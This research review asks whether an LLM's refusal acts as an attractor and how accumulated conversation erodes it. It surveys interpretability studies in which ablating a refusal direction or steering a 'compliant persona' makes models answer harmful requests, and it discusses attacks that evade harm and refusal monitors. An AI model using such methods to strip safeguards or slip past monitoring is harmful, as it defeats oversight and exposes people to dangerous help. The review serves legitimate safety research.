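# Is refusal an attractor state, and how does accumulated context erode it?

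## What it would mean for refusal to be an attractor

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models further to turn them into chat assistants, and part of that training teaches the assistant to decline certain requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. Declining a request is called refusal, and giving the requested help is called compliance.

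A model that refuses a request at the start of a conversation may grant the same request after a long exchange. One way to think about this comes from dynamical systems theory, which studies what happens when a rule is applied repeatedly to its own results. Refusal might be an attractor, a state to which a system returns after small disturbances. Accumulated conversation would then either push the model out of that state or weaken the state until it no longer exists. The idea is useful because it makes testable predictions. But the term is easy to apply loosely to any behaviour that tends to persist, so most of what follows tries to define it precisely.

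Researchers have to decide which replies count as refusals, because some fall between a flat "no" and full help, such as partial answers, safer substitutes and lectures that end in the requested information. Some systems label refusals themselves. Anthropic's programming interface, for example, marks a refused request as such and gives the category of policy involved. More often, researchers judge the text of the reply by reading it or having a second model read it.

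### From context to reply

A chat model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then draws one token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely ones. The software appends the token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times for a long reply. Because of the sampling, the model can refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next, so it makes more sense to speak of a refusal rate than to say that a model "refuses" a request.

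The same procedure applies to conversation. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, says that all models of this type "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they have had chat training. Software turns a conversation into such a sequence by laying the messages end to end. The guide adds that many formats also insert special markers to show who is speaking. The resulting text is the context, which is everything the model receives when it writes its next word, including the user's earlier messages and the model's own earlier replies.

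A deployed model carries nothing from one turn (a user message and the reply) to the next except the text of the conversation. Training set the model's internal numbers, and the conversation does not change them. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the developer continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default. Both companies can also store a conversation on their own servers, which saves the developer from resending it but does not give the model a memory. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens as input because the model has to process them again.

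This makes it convenient to experiment on refusal. An experimenter can run one context a hundred times to measure the refusal rate at that point in the conversation, or go back three turns and try a different continuation. Anthropic's guide says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", so a researcher can also give a model a record of refusals it never made and see what difference they make. All these experiments are limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens in a single request, which covers the input, the reply and any hidden reasoning. If a conversation outgrows the window, some of it has to be removed.

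### The conversation as a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next. A conversation fits this description if the state is the context. The model writes a reply, the reply joins the context, and the enlarged context shapes the following reply. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, wrote this down formally. In their account the model is a map with no memory of its own, the window of recent text does duty as memory, and the feeding back of output into input is what creates dynamics at all. For a conversation they add an outside input, so that

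x(next) = F(x, u),

where x is the context and u is whatever the user types.

The user's input, u, makes it hard to apply the idea of an attractor to a chat model. Textbook attractors are defined for systems that run without outside input or under constant conditions, but a user's messages change from turn to turn. Suppose a model refuses at turn 1 and complies at turn 10. If the tenth message asked for something milder than the first, the model may have just responded differently to a different request, with no attractor involved. An attractor can therefore be defined for a chat model only with the input held fixed, meaning that the user repeats the same request or makes requests of the same kind and severity. Any experiment in which the pressure rises from turn to turn changes both the model's state and its input, and needs some way to separate the two.

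We also have to choose a time scale, because a state can evolve over the layers of the model, the words of a reply, or the turns of a conversation.

A model computes each token in successive stages called layers. Each layer adds an update to the activation, the list of numbers that represents a piece of text at that stage, so activations trace a path through the model. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reviews research that treats this path as the trajectory of a dynamical system, but adds that the motion from layer to layer is not enough to establish what the model is computing. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied these paths in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers. They moved activations off the normal path and observed how later layers changed them. They report self-correcting trajectories, with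 attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, though they were not studying refusal. A path of 32 layers is short, and each new token starts a new one, so a state has little room to settle in the long-run sense. The refusal direction also belongs to this scale. It is a direction in activation space along which refused and answered requests differ, and researchers can use it to cause or prevent refusal.

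Each word of a reply becomes part of the context for the next. A reply that begins with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal, because texts that begin that way usually do.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved a result that limits what "attractor" can mean. They treated every possible content of the context window as one state in an enormous but finite list. Because sampling leaves every token some probability, a model that keeps writing forever can get from any full window to any other, and so it has exactly one long-run distribution over texts, whatever the prompt was. Strictly speaking, any lasting state of a sampled model is therefore metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but chance fluctuations eventually end it. In a toy model with a vocabulary of two symbols, the effect of the starting point was gone after about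 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and 30 steps at a temperature of 2, but it remained after a million steps at 0.2. With a real vocabulary and context window, the wait would be extremely long. The theorem also doesn't account for messages from a user. For practical purposes, a refusing state would count as an attractor if it outlasted any conversation that people actually have.

The scale of turns matters most here because context accumulates across them. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) modelled refusal at this scale, using variables such as "pressure" and "competence" inferred from the record of a conversation. The model is explicitly descriptive, in that its variables summarise the logs and are not known to correspond to anything inside the language model.

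A finding on one of these scales does not carry over to another. A model could return to refusal mid-sentence yet show no persistence between turns, or the reverse.

### A model with one variable

The other terms are easiest to define with an illustrative example, in which one short rule shows every property in question. Nobody has fitted the example to data, and its numbers don't describe any actual language model.

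Let m be the tendency to refuse at a given turn, running from −1 (always complies) to +1 (always refuses), so that the refusal rate is (1 + m)/2. The user sends the same kind of request every turn. The tendency at the next turn is

next m = tanh((k m + h)/2).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to +1. h measures how strongly the request itself favours refusal, and is large and positive for a plainly harmful request and negative for one that looks innocent. k measures how strongly past behaviour influences the next response. Equivalently, k m + h is the log-odds of refusing next time. If k is zero, the refusal rate depends on the request alone.

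With k = 3 and h = 0, the pull from the past is strong and the request is exactly borderline. If the refusal rate starts at 60%, it rises to 65%, 71%, 77%, 84% and 88% over the next five turns and eventually settles at about 93%. If it starts at 40%, it falls symmetrically to about 7%. These two final rates are attractors. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it, and here the refusing state's basin is every rate above 50%. A rate of exactly 50% stays the same, but even the slightest deviation from it grows, so 50% is the boundary between the two basins and not an attractor.

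Two stable states exist only if k exceeds 2. When h = 0, the rule multiplies a small deviation from m = 0 by k/2 each turn, so the deviation shrinks and m returns to 0 if k is below 2. If k is above 2, the deviation grows until the flattening of the tanh curve stops it, and m settles on one side of 0 or the other.

When the experimenter changes the request slowly and watches where the system settles, h serves as a control parameter. The table gives the refusal rate at which the rule settles for each value of h.

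| h | k = 3, starting from refusal | k = 3, starting from compliance | k = 1.5, either start |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 96% | 96% | 80% |
| +0.4 | 96% | 18% | 77% |
| 0 | 93% | 7% | 50% |
| −0.4 | 82% | 4% | 23% |
| −0.5 | 4% | 4% | 20% |

With k = 3, a refusing system changes little as h falls from +0.5 through 0 to −0.4. At h = −0.415, the refusing state meets the boundary of its basin and both disappear. The refusal rate is still 79% just before this point, but just after it the only stable rate left is 4%. A tipping point is a value of the control parameter at which an attractor disappears, so that the system must move elsewhere.

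The refusal rate can fall slowly after the refusing state disappears. If h drops at once from 0 to −0.5 and stays there, the refusing state is gone from the first turn, but the refusal rate takes nine turns to fall from 93% to 75% and another nine to reach 11%. An observer would see a long spell of mostly refusing, followed by a collapse, under a request that never changed, and could easily mistake the cause for something that happened around the fifteenth turn.

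Returning h to 0 does not restore refusal. When h rises from −0.5 back to 0, the system keeps complying and its refusal rate settles at 7%, although the rate was 93% at the same value of h on the way down. Refusal returns only once h passes +0.415, where the complying state disappears. Plotted against h, the refusal rate traces a loop, with a downward jump at −0.415 and an upward jump at +0.415. Between those values, the rate depends on the system's earlier state as well as on h, which is called hysteresis.

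As a system approaches some kinds of tipping point, including this kind, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. At h = 0, a small disturbance to the refusing state shrinks to 0.39 of its size each turn, so about 6% of it remains after three turns. At h = −0.4, close to the edge, it shrinks only to 0.87 of its size each turn, and the same recovery takes about twenty turns. The basin is also narrower there, with the refusing state at 82% and the boundary at 75%, so a disturbance that the system would have absorbed at h = 0 can push it across the boundary.

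The right-hand column of the table, where k = 1.5, shows that past behaviour can amplify the effect of a request without creating a second stable state. There is one stable state for every value of h, which moves smoothly as h changes and retraces its path when h returns. Moving h from +0.5 to −0.5 lowers the refusal rate from 80% to 20%, whereas with k = 0 it would fall only from 62% to 38%. So a demonstration that earlier refusals make later ones more likely would not, on its own, establish a second stable state, because that requires the effect to exceed a threshold.

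The rule above feeds the refusal rate back into itself, as if the model responded to its general record. Suppose instead that the model responds only to its last reply, scored +1 for a refusal and −1 for anything else. With k = 3 and h = 0, a refusal then follows a refusal 95% of the time, and a run of refusals lasts 21 turns on average before it ends by chance. This is a metastable state, and in a ten-turn conversation it would look just like a permanent one. But the long-run refusal rate is 50% from any starting point, and it changes smoothly with h. Long runs of the same behaviour can therefore occur without a tipping point.

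### What models do in closed loops

Language models settle into stable patterns, at least when their context is mostly their own output.

The clearest case of an attractor is repeated paraphrase. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models reword a sentence, then reword the result, for 15 rounds. The wording fell into a cycle of length two, with each version resembling the one from two rounds earlier, even though most things can be said in many ways. Their measure of this repetition, which equals 1 when it is perfect, was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The cycle persisted when the instructions changed between rounds and when the text was passed among four different models, so it cannot be a quirk of one model.

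Wang and colleagues also disturbed the loop, as a test for an attractor requires, by altering 5% of the text after every round. This weakened the pull but did not eliminate it. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66 and swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) suggests that this depends completely on the task. When the model was repeatedly instructed to paraphrase, the text converged on a stable meaning. When the same model was instructed to negate, the sequence never settled. Tacheny saw no cycles, but this probably doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because the measurements compared meanings, and two alternating wordings of one thought have nearly the same meaning. The repeated instruction acts as the fixed input, so a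 claim that refusal is an attractor must specify which requests it applies to.

Conversations between models are a looser case, since each turn adds new content. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. Debates on the same topic started out similar, then diverged by model. Each model's final replies clustered in their own region, and the distance to the nearest other model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of the model's own replies. The pattern held when the models discussed the topics without assigned sides. The regions differ partly because the models have different conversational habits. Claude Haiku, for instance, tended to comment on the conversation itself.

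When two different models talked to each other, each usually moved partway towards the other's habits, though by different amounts. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way to the region where its partner's conversations usually end, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. These figures only measure where conversations end. Nobody disturbed a settled conversation to see whether it would return, so "attractor" is a likely but untested interpretation.

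Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, come closest to measuring a restoring force between turns. Their subject was the gradual loss of instructions in long conversations. At each turn they measured how far a model's word probabilities had diverged from those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that served as the reference, and they then fitted a straight line to the change in divergence as a function of its current level:

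change in D = a + b D.

A negative b means that large divergences tend to shrink, and the system then has an equilibrium at −a/b. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4, or 17.6 when the experimenters reminded the model of its goal along the way. Divergence levelled off, which is good evidence against the common picture of steady decay. It is weaker evidence for a restoring force, because b would also be negative if D jumped about at random around a constant level, with no memory, since high values would still tend to be followed by lower ones. The method also fits a straight line, which crosses zero only once, so it could not find more than one equilibrium. The interesting claim about refusal is that there are two, with a boundary between them.

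### Four tests

Together, these definitions give four conditions that refusal would have to meet to be an attractor. Meeting one is not enough, since the rule with k = 1.5 meets some of them.

For refusal to be an attractor, it would have to return after a small disturbance. To test this, an experimenter could keep the kind of request fixed, push the model slightly towards compliance, stop pushing, and check whether the refusal rate climbs back. A large enough push should move the model out of refusal permanently. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes measuring the smallest push that takes a model out of a mode such as refusal and dividing it by the smallest push that takes the model in. Kelly treats a ratio above 1 as a sign of an attractor, but offers no data. The ratio compares the sizes of the basins, so it does not show whether they exist.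 In the rule above, with k = 3 and h = 0, there are two attractors, but the ratio is exactly 1 because their basins are the same size. Kelly also suggests checking whether the exit is gradual or sudden, which is a better test.

If refusal were an attractor, there would have to be a tipping point. As the control parameter changes in small steps, with time to settle at each, the refusal rate should stay high and then drop within a narrow range of parameter values. A steep but continuous curve does not qualify, though coarse steps make it hard to distinguish from a jump. An average over many requests can mislead in either direction. If each request tips at a different parameter value, the average will slope gently. If requests merely differ in how harmful they look, a jump on one request may reflect only that request's wording.

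Hysteresis is the most informative of the four, but it needs the most careful testing. A stateless model's behaviour depends only on its context, so restoring the entire context also restores the behaviour. Any hysteresis must therefore come from text that remains in the context. To test for it, the experimenter removes the pressure, keeps the model's own compliant replies, and checks whether those replies lead the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The experimenter must also rule out a simpler explanation, that the remaining replies contain information that makes the new request look harmless.

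Last, recovery should slow down as the tipping point approaches. To test this, the experimenter applies the same small disturbance at several levels of pressure and counts the turns until the refusal rate returns to its earlier level. This would be the most useful property in practice, since it could reveal an approaching tipping point while the model was still refusing. It is also the easiest to find by accident, because recovery can slow without a tipping point. With k = 1.5, lowering h from +1 to 0 slows recovery markedly, raising the share of a disturbance that survives each turn from 0.27 to 0.75, but no tipping point follows. Slower recovery is evidence for an attractor only if the share keeps rising towards 1 and a jump follows.

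## The direction inside models that controls refusal

The refusal rate changes only after a model has started to comply. In open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can look earlier by reading the activations while the model is still processing the request. Many researchers now summarise those activations in one number, the refusal projection. If it tracked refusal accurately, it could serve as m in the one-variable model and show how close a refusing model is to complying.

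### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the method that later studies build on. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the activations at the markers that the chat template puts between the user's message and the reply. At that point the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. For each layer and each marker, they averaged the activations within each set and subtracted:

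r = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests.

The result is a vector in activation space that points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. Features that both sets of requests share, such as being instructions in English, cancel out.

This gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and marker. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues measured the log-odds that a reply would begin with a typical refusal opening, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They picked the candidate whose removal lowered these log-odds most on harmful requests. Adding the candidate also had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode only the opening words of an apology.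 For Llama 3 8B, the chosen direction came from layer 12 of 32.

Scaling r to length 1 gives the refusal direction, r̂. The refusal projection of an activation x is then

p = r̂ · x,

which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10), the projection is 3 + 8 = 11.

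Removing the direction, or ablation, subtracts exactly this part of the activation:

x′ = x − p r̂.

In the example x′ is (−1.6, 1.2), and its projection is zero. Everything at right angles to r̂ stays as it was. The opposite intervention adds the original arrow to the activation:

x′ = x + r.

Pushing activations along a direction in this way is called steering. Arditi and colleagues added r at a single layer but removed r̂ at every layer, and they did both at every token.

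### What removing and adding it does

The experiments covered 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

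The effect of ablation varied across models. After a permanent edit that is mathematically equivalent to ablation, Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78% of 159 test requests, up from 8.5%. Llama 2 70B gave them to 63%, but to only 4.4% when the test included its default system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. That prompt contains safety guidelines, but adding the same guidelines to Qwen 7B only lowered its rate of harmful answers from 79% to 76%. So in Llama 2, text elsewhere in the context could sustain refusal after the direction was gone. The effect of adding the direction also varied. It raised the average log-odds of refusing a harmless request to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but only to 0.1, or about even odds, in Llama 3 70B.

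The edit lowered scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 1% on average, but it reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in every model.

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect when someone intervenes on it, and noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method could not settle this, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The two sets of requests whose activations they averaged therefore differed in both harmfulness and refusal.

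### More than one direction

Models also decline harmless requests, for instance when a question is too vague. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions that treat the model as a person, and of incomplete requests. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions score very close to 0. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and a few were close to 0, so the directions are related but clearly different.

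Steering with them nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested Gemma on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. When they steered it strongly along any of the 11 directions, it refused at least 92% of both kinds. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, with one producing moral objections and another brief statements of confusion.

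Geometry explains part of this similarity. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a push of 100 units along one moves the activation 50 units along the other. Strong pushes also make any set of directions look alike once nearly every reply is a refusal. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at weaker strengths, which is more telling. Joad and colleagues then used a separately trained model called a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into simpler features. They found a small core of features that recur across the kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one or a few kinds.

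The directions differed more under ablation than under steering. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction overturned at most 14% of refusals in a mixed test set, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories overturned 81%. The paper also reports that removing the general safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the mixed test, where removing that direction overturned only 2% of refusals in Gemma. This inconsistency makes the steering results easier to rely on than the ablation results.

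Differences in topic could explain some of the geometry, since a request for hate speech and an incomplete question have little in common. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls for topic with 213 matched sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a detail about a person who doesn't exist, and another asks for something the model shouldn't give, such as the same detail about a real private person. The other two are near-identical prompts that the model should answer. Son and colleagues computed a direction for each type of refusal by subtracting the matched controls.

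The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best, across three models and a retrained version of each. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The parts specific to each type became distinct mainly in the last layers. In those layers, the shared part favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

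*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the general picture, finding partly shared directions for declining over ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety. It also notes that Son and colleagues only tested adding the directions to prompts that the model would otherwise answer. They did not remove a direction from a refusal to see whether the refusal depended on it.

A single direction is therefore a reasonable summary of a safety refusal. It works poorly for a conversation in which the model's reason for refusing changes, say from "this is dangerous" to "I don't have enough information", because the projection onto that direction could fall while the model keeps refusing.

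### Persona

A model can also stop refusing because the character it is playing changes. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting activations under instructions to be forthcoming with those under instructions to be evasive. They added this direction at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave the models 313 harmful requests, and tried several ways to restore refusal.

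| Intervention | Llama refusal rate | Qwen refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 69% |
| Compliant persona added at layer 20 | 2% | 32% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 3% | 23% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 43% | 70% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 66% | 70% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 97% | 67% |
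| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 86% | 76% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 2% | 32% |

The persona direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it did not work simply by cancelling refusal. Adding the refusal direction after the persona push partly restored refusal, but adding it before did not. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes a refusal but that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. In support of this, the late additions caused no refusals on 50 harmless prompts, so they were not just making the model refuse everything.

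The evidence for this account is weaker than the drop from 97% to 2% suggests. Only 42% of Llama's replies under the persona push were harmful answers. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, and such replies are typically incoherent or off topic. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 is almost guaranteed to restore refusal, since it undoes the push at the same layer. As Zhong and Li acknowledge, the early addition may also have caused a separate failure. A safety classifier flagged 98% of the resulting Llama replies as unsafe, but a second judge found practically no harmful information in them, which suggests that the intervention had disrupted the text itself.

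The "compliant persona" direction partly measures willingness to answer, not only persona, because some of the evasive instructions told the model to refuse or withhold information. Even so, a push almost at right angles to the refusal direction can greatly reduce refusal. Long role-play might have the same effect through the context, and someone monitoring only the refusal projection at an earlier layer would miss it.

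### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed the ambiguity that Arditi and colleagues had left open. They studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. At the last word of the user's message, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so accepted harmful requests were close to refused harmful ones. At the end of the template markers that follow the message, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between a harm direction taken from the first position and a refusal direction taken from the second.

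Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so distinguishing them required a test in which their effects would differ. The model had to say whether a request could cause harm, answering only "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, it answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words of refusal. For harmless requests, the result is ambiguous because "No" is both the model's honest answer and a negative word. Harmful requests are a better test because the correct answer is "Certainly". Adding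 the refusal direction changed the model's answer to "No", whereas a stronger perception of harm should make "Certainly" more likely.

Later work partly confirms the split between the harm and refusal directions and shows that it depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B are closest around layer 12 and separate in the late layers, and it found a similar structure in five model families. Arditi and colleagues also took their direction from layer 12 in the closely related Llama 3 8B, so their direction probably combines harm and refusal.

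*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a contrary result, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 between the harm and refusal directions across five models. The choice of position may also explain this difference, because the paper takes its refusal direction from the point where the model is about to reply. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) again found the two directions partly distinct, in multi-turn conversations.

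Chua and colleagues also measured both projections during three known attacks. Ordinary harmful requests score high on both. One attack lowered the refusal projection but left the harm projection high, and another lowered both. The third lowered the harm projection but left the refusal projection high, and the model still complied. The third attack is the clearest counterexample to the idea that one number tracks refusal, at least in the late layer they measured.

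They then retrained models so that harm and refusal would rise together, which cut the average success rate of attacks to less than a quarter of what it had been. The retraining also included examples of explicit refusals, which may account for part of the drop.

Perceiving harm is in turn narrower than moral judgement. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied parts of the activation from one request into a matched request in the open model OLMo-3 to see which behaviours changed. Copying more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgements further, but the effect on refusal levelled off once the copied part included harm. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 eliminated refusal but barely affected moral judgement. This may not hold generally, since refusal in Llama appeared to draw on broader moral content. In GPT-OSS, which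 reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning could change whether the model refused.

### Control is not stability

None of these experiments tests whether refusal is an attractor. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token throughout the response, so refusal could not return. In the one-variable model, an experimenter could also hold the refusal rate at zero whatever the value of k. The value of k affects the rate only after the experimenter stops holding it there. With h = 0, the rate then goes straight back to 50% if k = 0, but settles at 7% if k = 3. A recovery test for steering therefore needs a push confined to one layer or a few words.

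Increasing the intervention gradually does not solve this. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a refusal direction in steps and finding how much removal made refusal fail. Even a sharp failure could be a steep response rather than a tipping point. Models also stopped refusing harmful tool calls, which are instructions to other software, with less removal than it took for the same requests in conversation. There may be no single critical value of the projection to look for.

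The projection can still be useful for measuring refusal where it works poorly for controlling it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a monitor reading the model's representation of harm caught every harmful prompt under one type of attack, with no false alarms. Adding the same harm direction could restore refusal to 71–83%, but only by making the model also refuse 40–50% of harmless prompts. Testing whether refusal is an attractor mostly requires measurement. A study that follows a conversation turn by turn could record the harm and persona projections alongside refusal, at both a middle and a late layer, and check them all against the model's replies. Without these additional measurements, it would be unclear whether a falling refusal projection means that the model has become more willing to help with something it still represents as harmful, or that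 the conversation has made the request look harmless.

Models that reason before answering need further checks, because they write a long stretch of text between the request and the decision. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that this reasoning disrupts simple steering along the refusal direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A projection taken at the end of the user's message may therefore poorly predict a decision the model reaches several hundred words later.

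## Whether a model corrects a push away from refusal within one reply

To test whether a model recovers within a single reply, researchers can alter either an activation at one layer or some words of the text, then let the model continue without further interference. Studies of altered activations broadly agree that later layers reduce small disturbances, but it is much less clear that this returns the model to refusal.

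### Valleys in activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped how a model's layers treat the surroundings of an activation. They took an activation x that the model had produced from ordinary text and rotated it towards another direction without changing its length. The rotated versions form a circle,

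γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where |x| is the length of the activation, x̂ is x scaled to length 1, u is a direction at right angles to it, and θ is the angle of rotation. At 0° the activation is intact, and at 90° nothing of it remains. They sent the points of this circle through one or more layers and recorded where each point came out.

They then measured the speed of the resulting curve, meaning how far the output moves when θ changes slightly. Compared with the rest of the circle, the layers squeeze neighbouring points together where the speed is low and stretch them apart where it is high. Finlayson and colleagues treat a valley of low speed as a basin and the peak between two valleys as its boundary. This is a weaker notion than a set of starting points that all lead to one attractor, because points in a valley could still drift apart, only more slowly than points elsewhere.

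Valleys might also reflect something trivial, such as the typical size of each number in an activation. To check, the researchers built artificial activations by shuffling, taking the first number from one real activation, the second from another, and so on. Each number keeps its usual average and spread, but the model never produced that combination. As a stricter control, they drew random activations that also preserved the correlations between pairs of numbers.

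On a circle through two real activations, a peak usually separated them, so each had its own valley, whereas two artificial activations generally shared one. The height of the peak alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher peak than a randomly chosen artificial pair with a probability of 0.94 to 0.996, depending on the control and the model (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B or Qwen 3 8B).

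The evidence for correction comes from a different measurement, the change in an activation's length from layer to layer. Real activations usually grow longer, whereas many layers shrink artificial ones. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations partway through a model, their growth gradually approached the normal rate over the following layers. The researchers infer that these layers had moved the artificial activations into the region where real ones lie. Because that region contains both refusals and compliant answers, activations can return to it without the model returning to refusal.

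### Pushing one token into refusal

The refusal experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and a refusal direction built in the usual way. While the model explained why the sky is blue, its activations lay in a valley on the compliance side, and at many tokens the refusal side had a shallower valley. While the model refused to answer a question about poisoning someone, its activations lay in a deep valley on the refusal side, and the compliance side often had a shallow one. This looks a lot like the two stable states of the one-variable model.

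Finlayson and colleagues then asked about the sky again and pushed the activation into the refusal valley only at the first token of the reply. The model refused, and its activations tended to stay on the refusal side after the push ended.

An attractor would produce this persistence, but so would ordinary text prediction, because a reply that opens like a refusal will most likely continue as one. Later tokens can also draw directly on the altered activations at the first token through attention, which lets a model use earlier parts of its context. Running the model again with the same first word and no push would separate these explanations. The experiment also shows only one harmless and one harmful question. Its push went from compliance into refusal, and leaving refusal could be easier or harder than entering it.

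In a quantitative test, the researchers pushed Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese, using either a fixed strength tuned in advance or a strength chosen each time to land the activation at the bottom of the Chinese valley. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the model's top choice was a Chinese character 74.8% of the time with the fixed strength and 77.9% when aiming for the valley. The gain is small but reliable, so the valleys have some bearing on what the model writes. Nobody has run the equivalent comparison for refusal.

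### Where the disturbance goes

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tracked a disturbance more directly by adding a vector for an unrelated concept, such as "dust" or "betrayal", to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence. They then compared each later layer with the same layer in an undisturbed run. Over these layers, the cosine similarity between the two runs rose back towards 1, and the part of the difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

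Neither measurement is conclusive on its own. Cosine similarity can recover simply because activations grow. Adding a disturbance of (0, 3) to an activation of (10, 0) gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.96. If later layers increase the first entry to 30 and leave the disturbance unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.995 without any correction. Growth can't explain the decay along the added vector, so later layers did cancel that part of the disturbance. But they may also have turned some of the disturbance into other directions, which this measurement would miss.

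Some of the disturbance survived elsewhere. In the layer right after it, all 32 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, responded most strongly to the disturbed sentence. The model could also identify which of ten sentences had been disturbed, with up to 88% accuracy when the disturbance came early. So an activation can recover while the disturbance continues to affect the reply through other tokens. A refusal projection that has returned to normal at one token therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

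The decay may help explain why Zhong and Li could partly counteract a persona push at layer 20 by adding the refusal direction at layer 22, but not by adding it at layer 14. Part of the layer 14 addition may have faded by layer 20. This is a guess, because Hahami and colleagues did not include refusal among the concepts they injected.

Models can also recover when an experimenter removes parts of them instead of adding a vector. Later parts compensate for the missing earlier ones, an effect called self-repair. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) review earlier work on it in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*.

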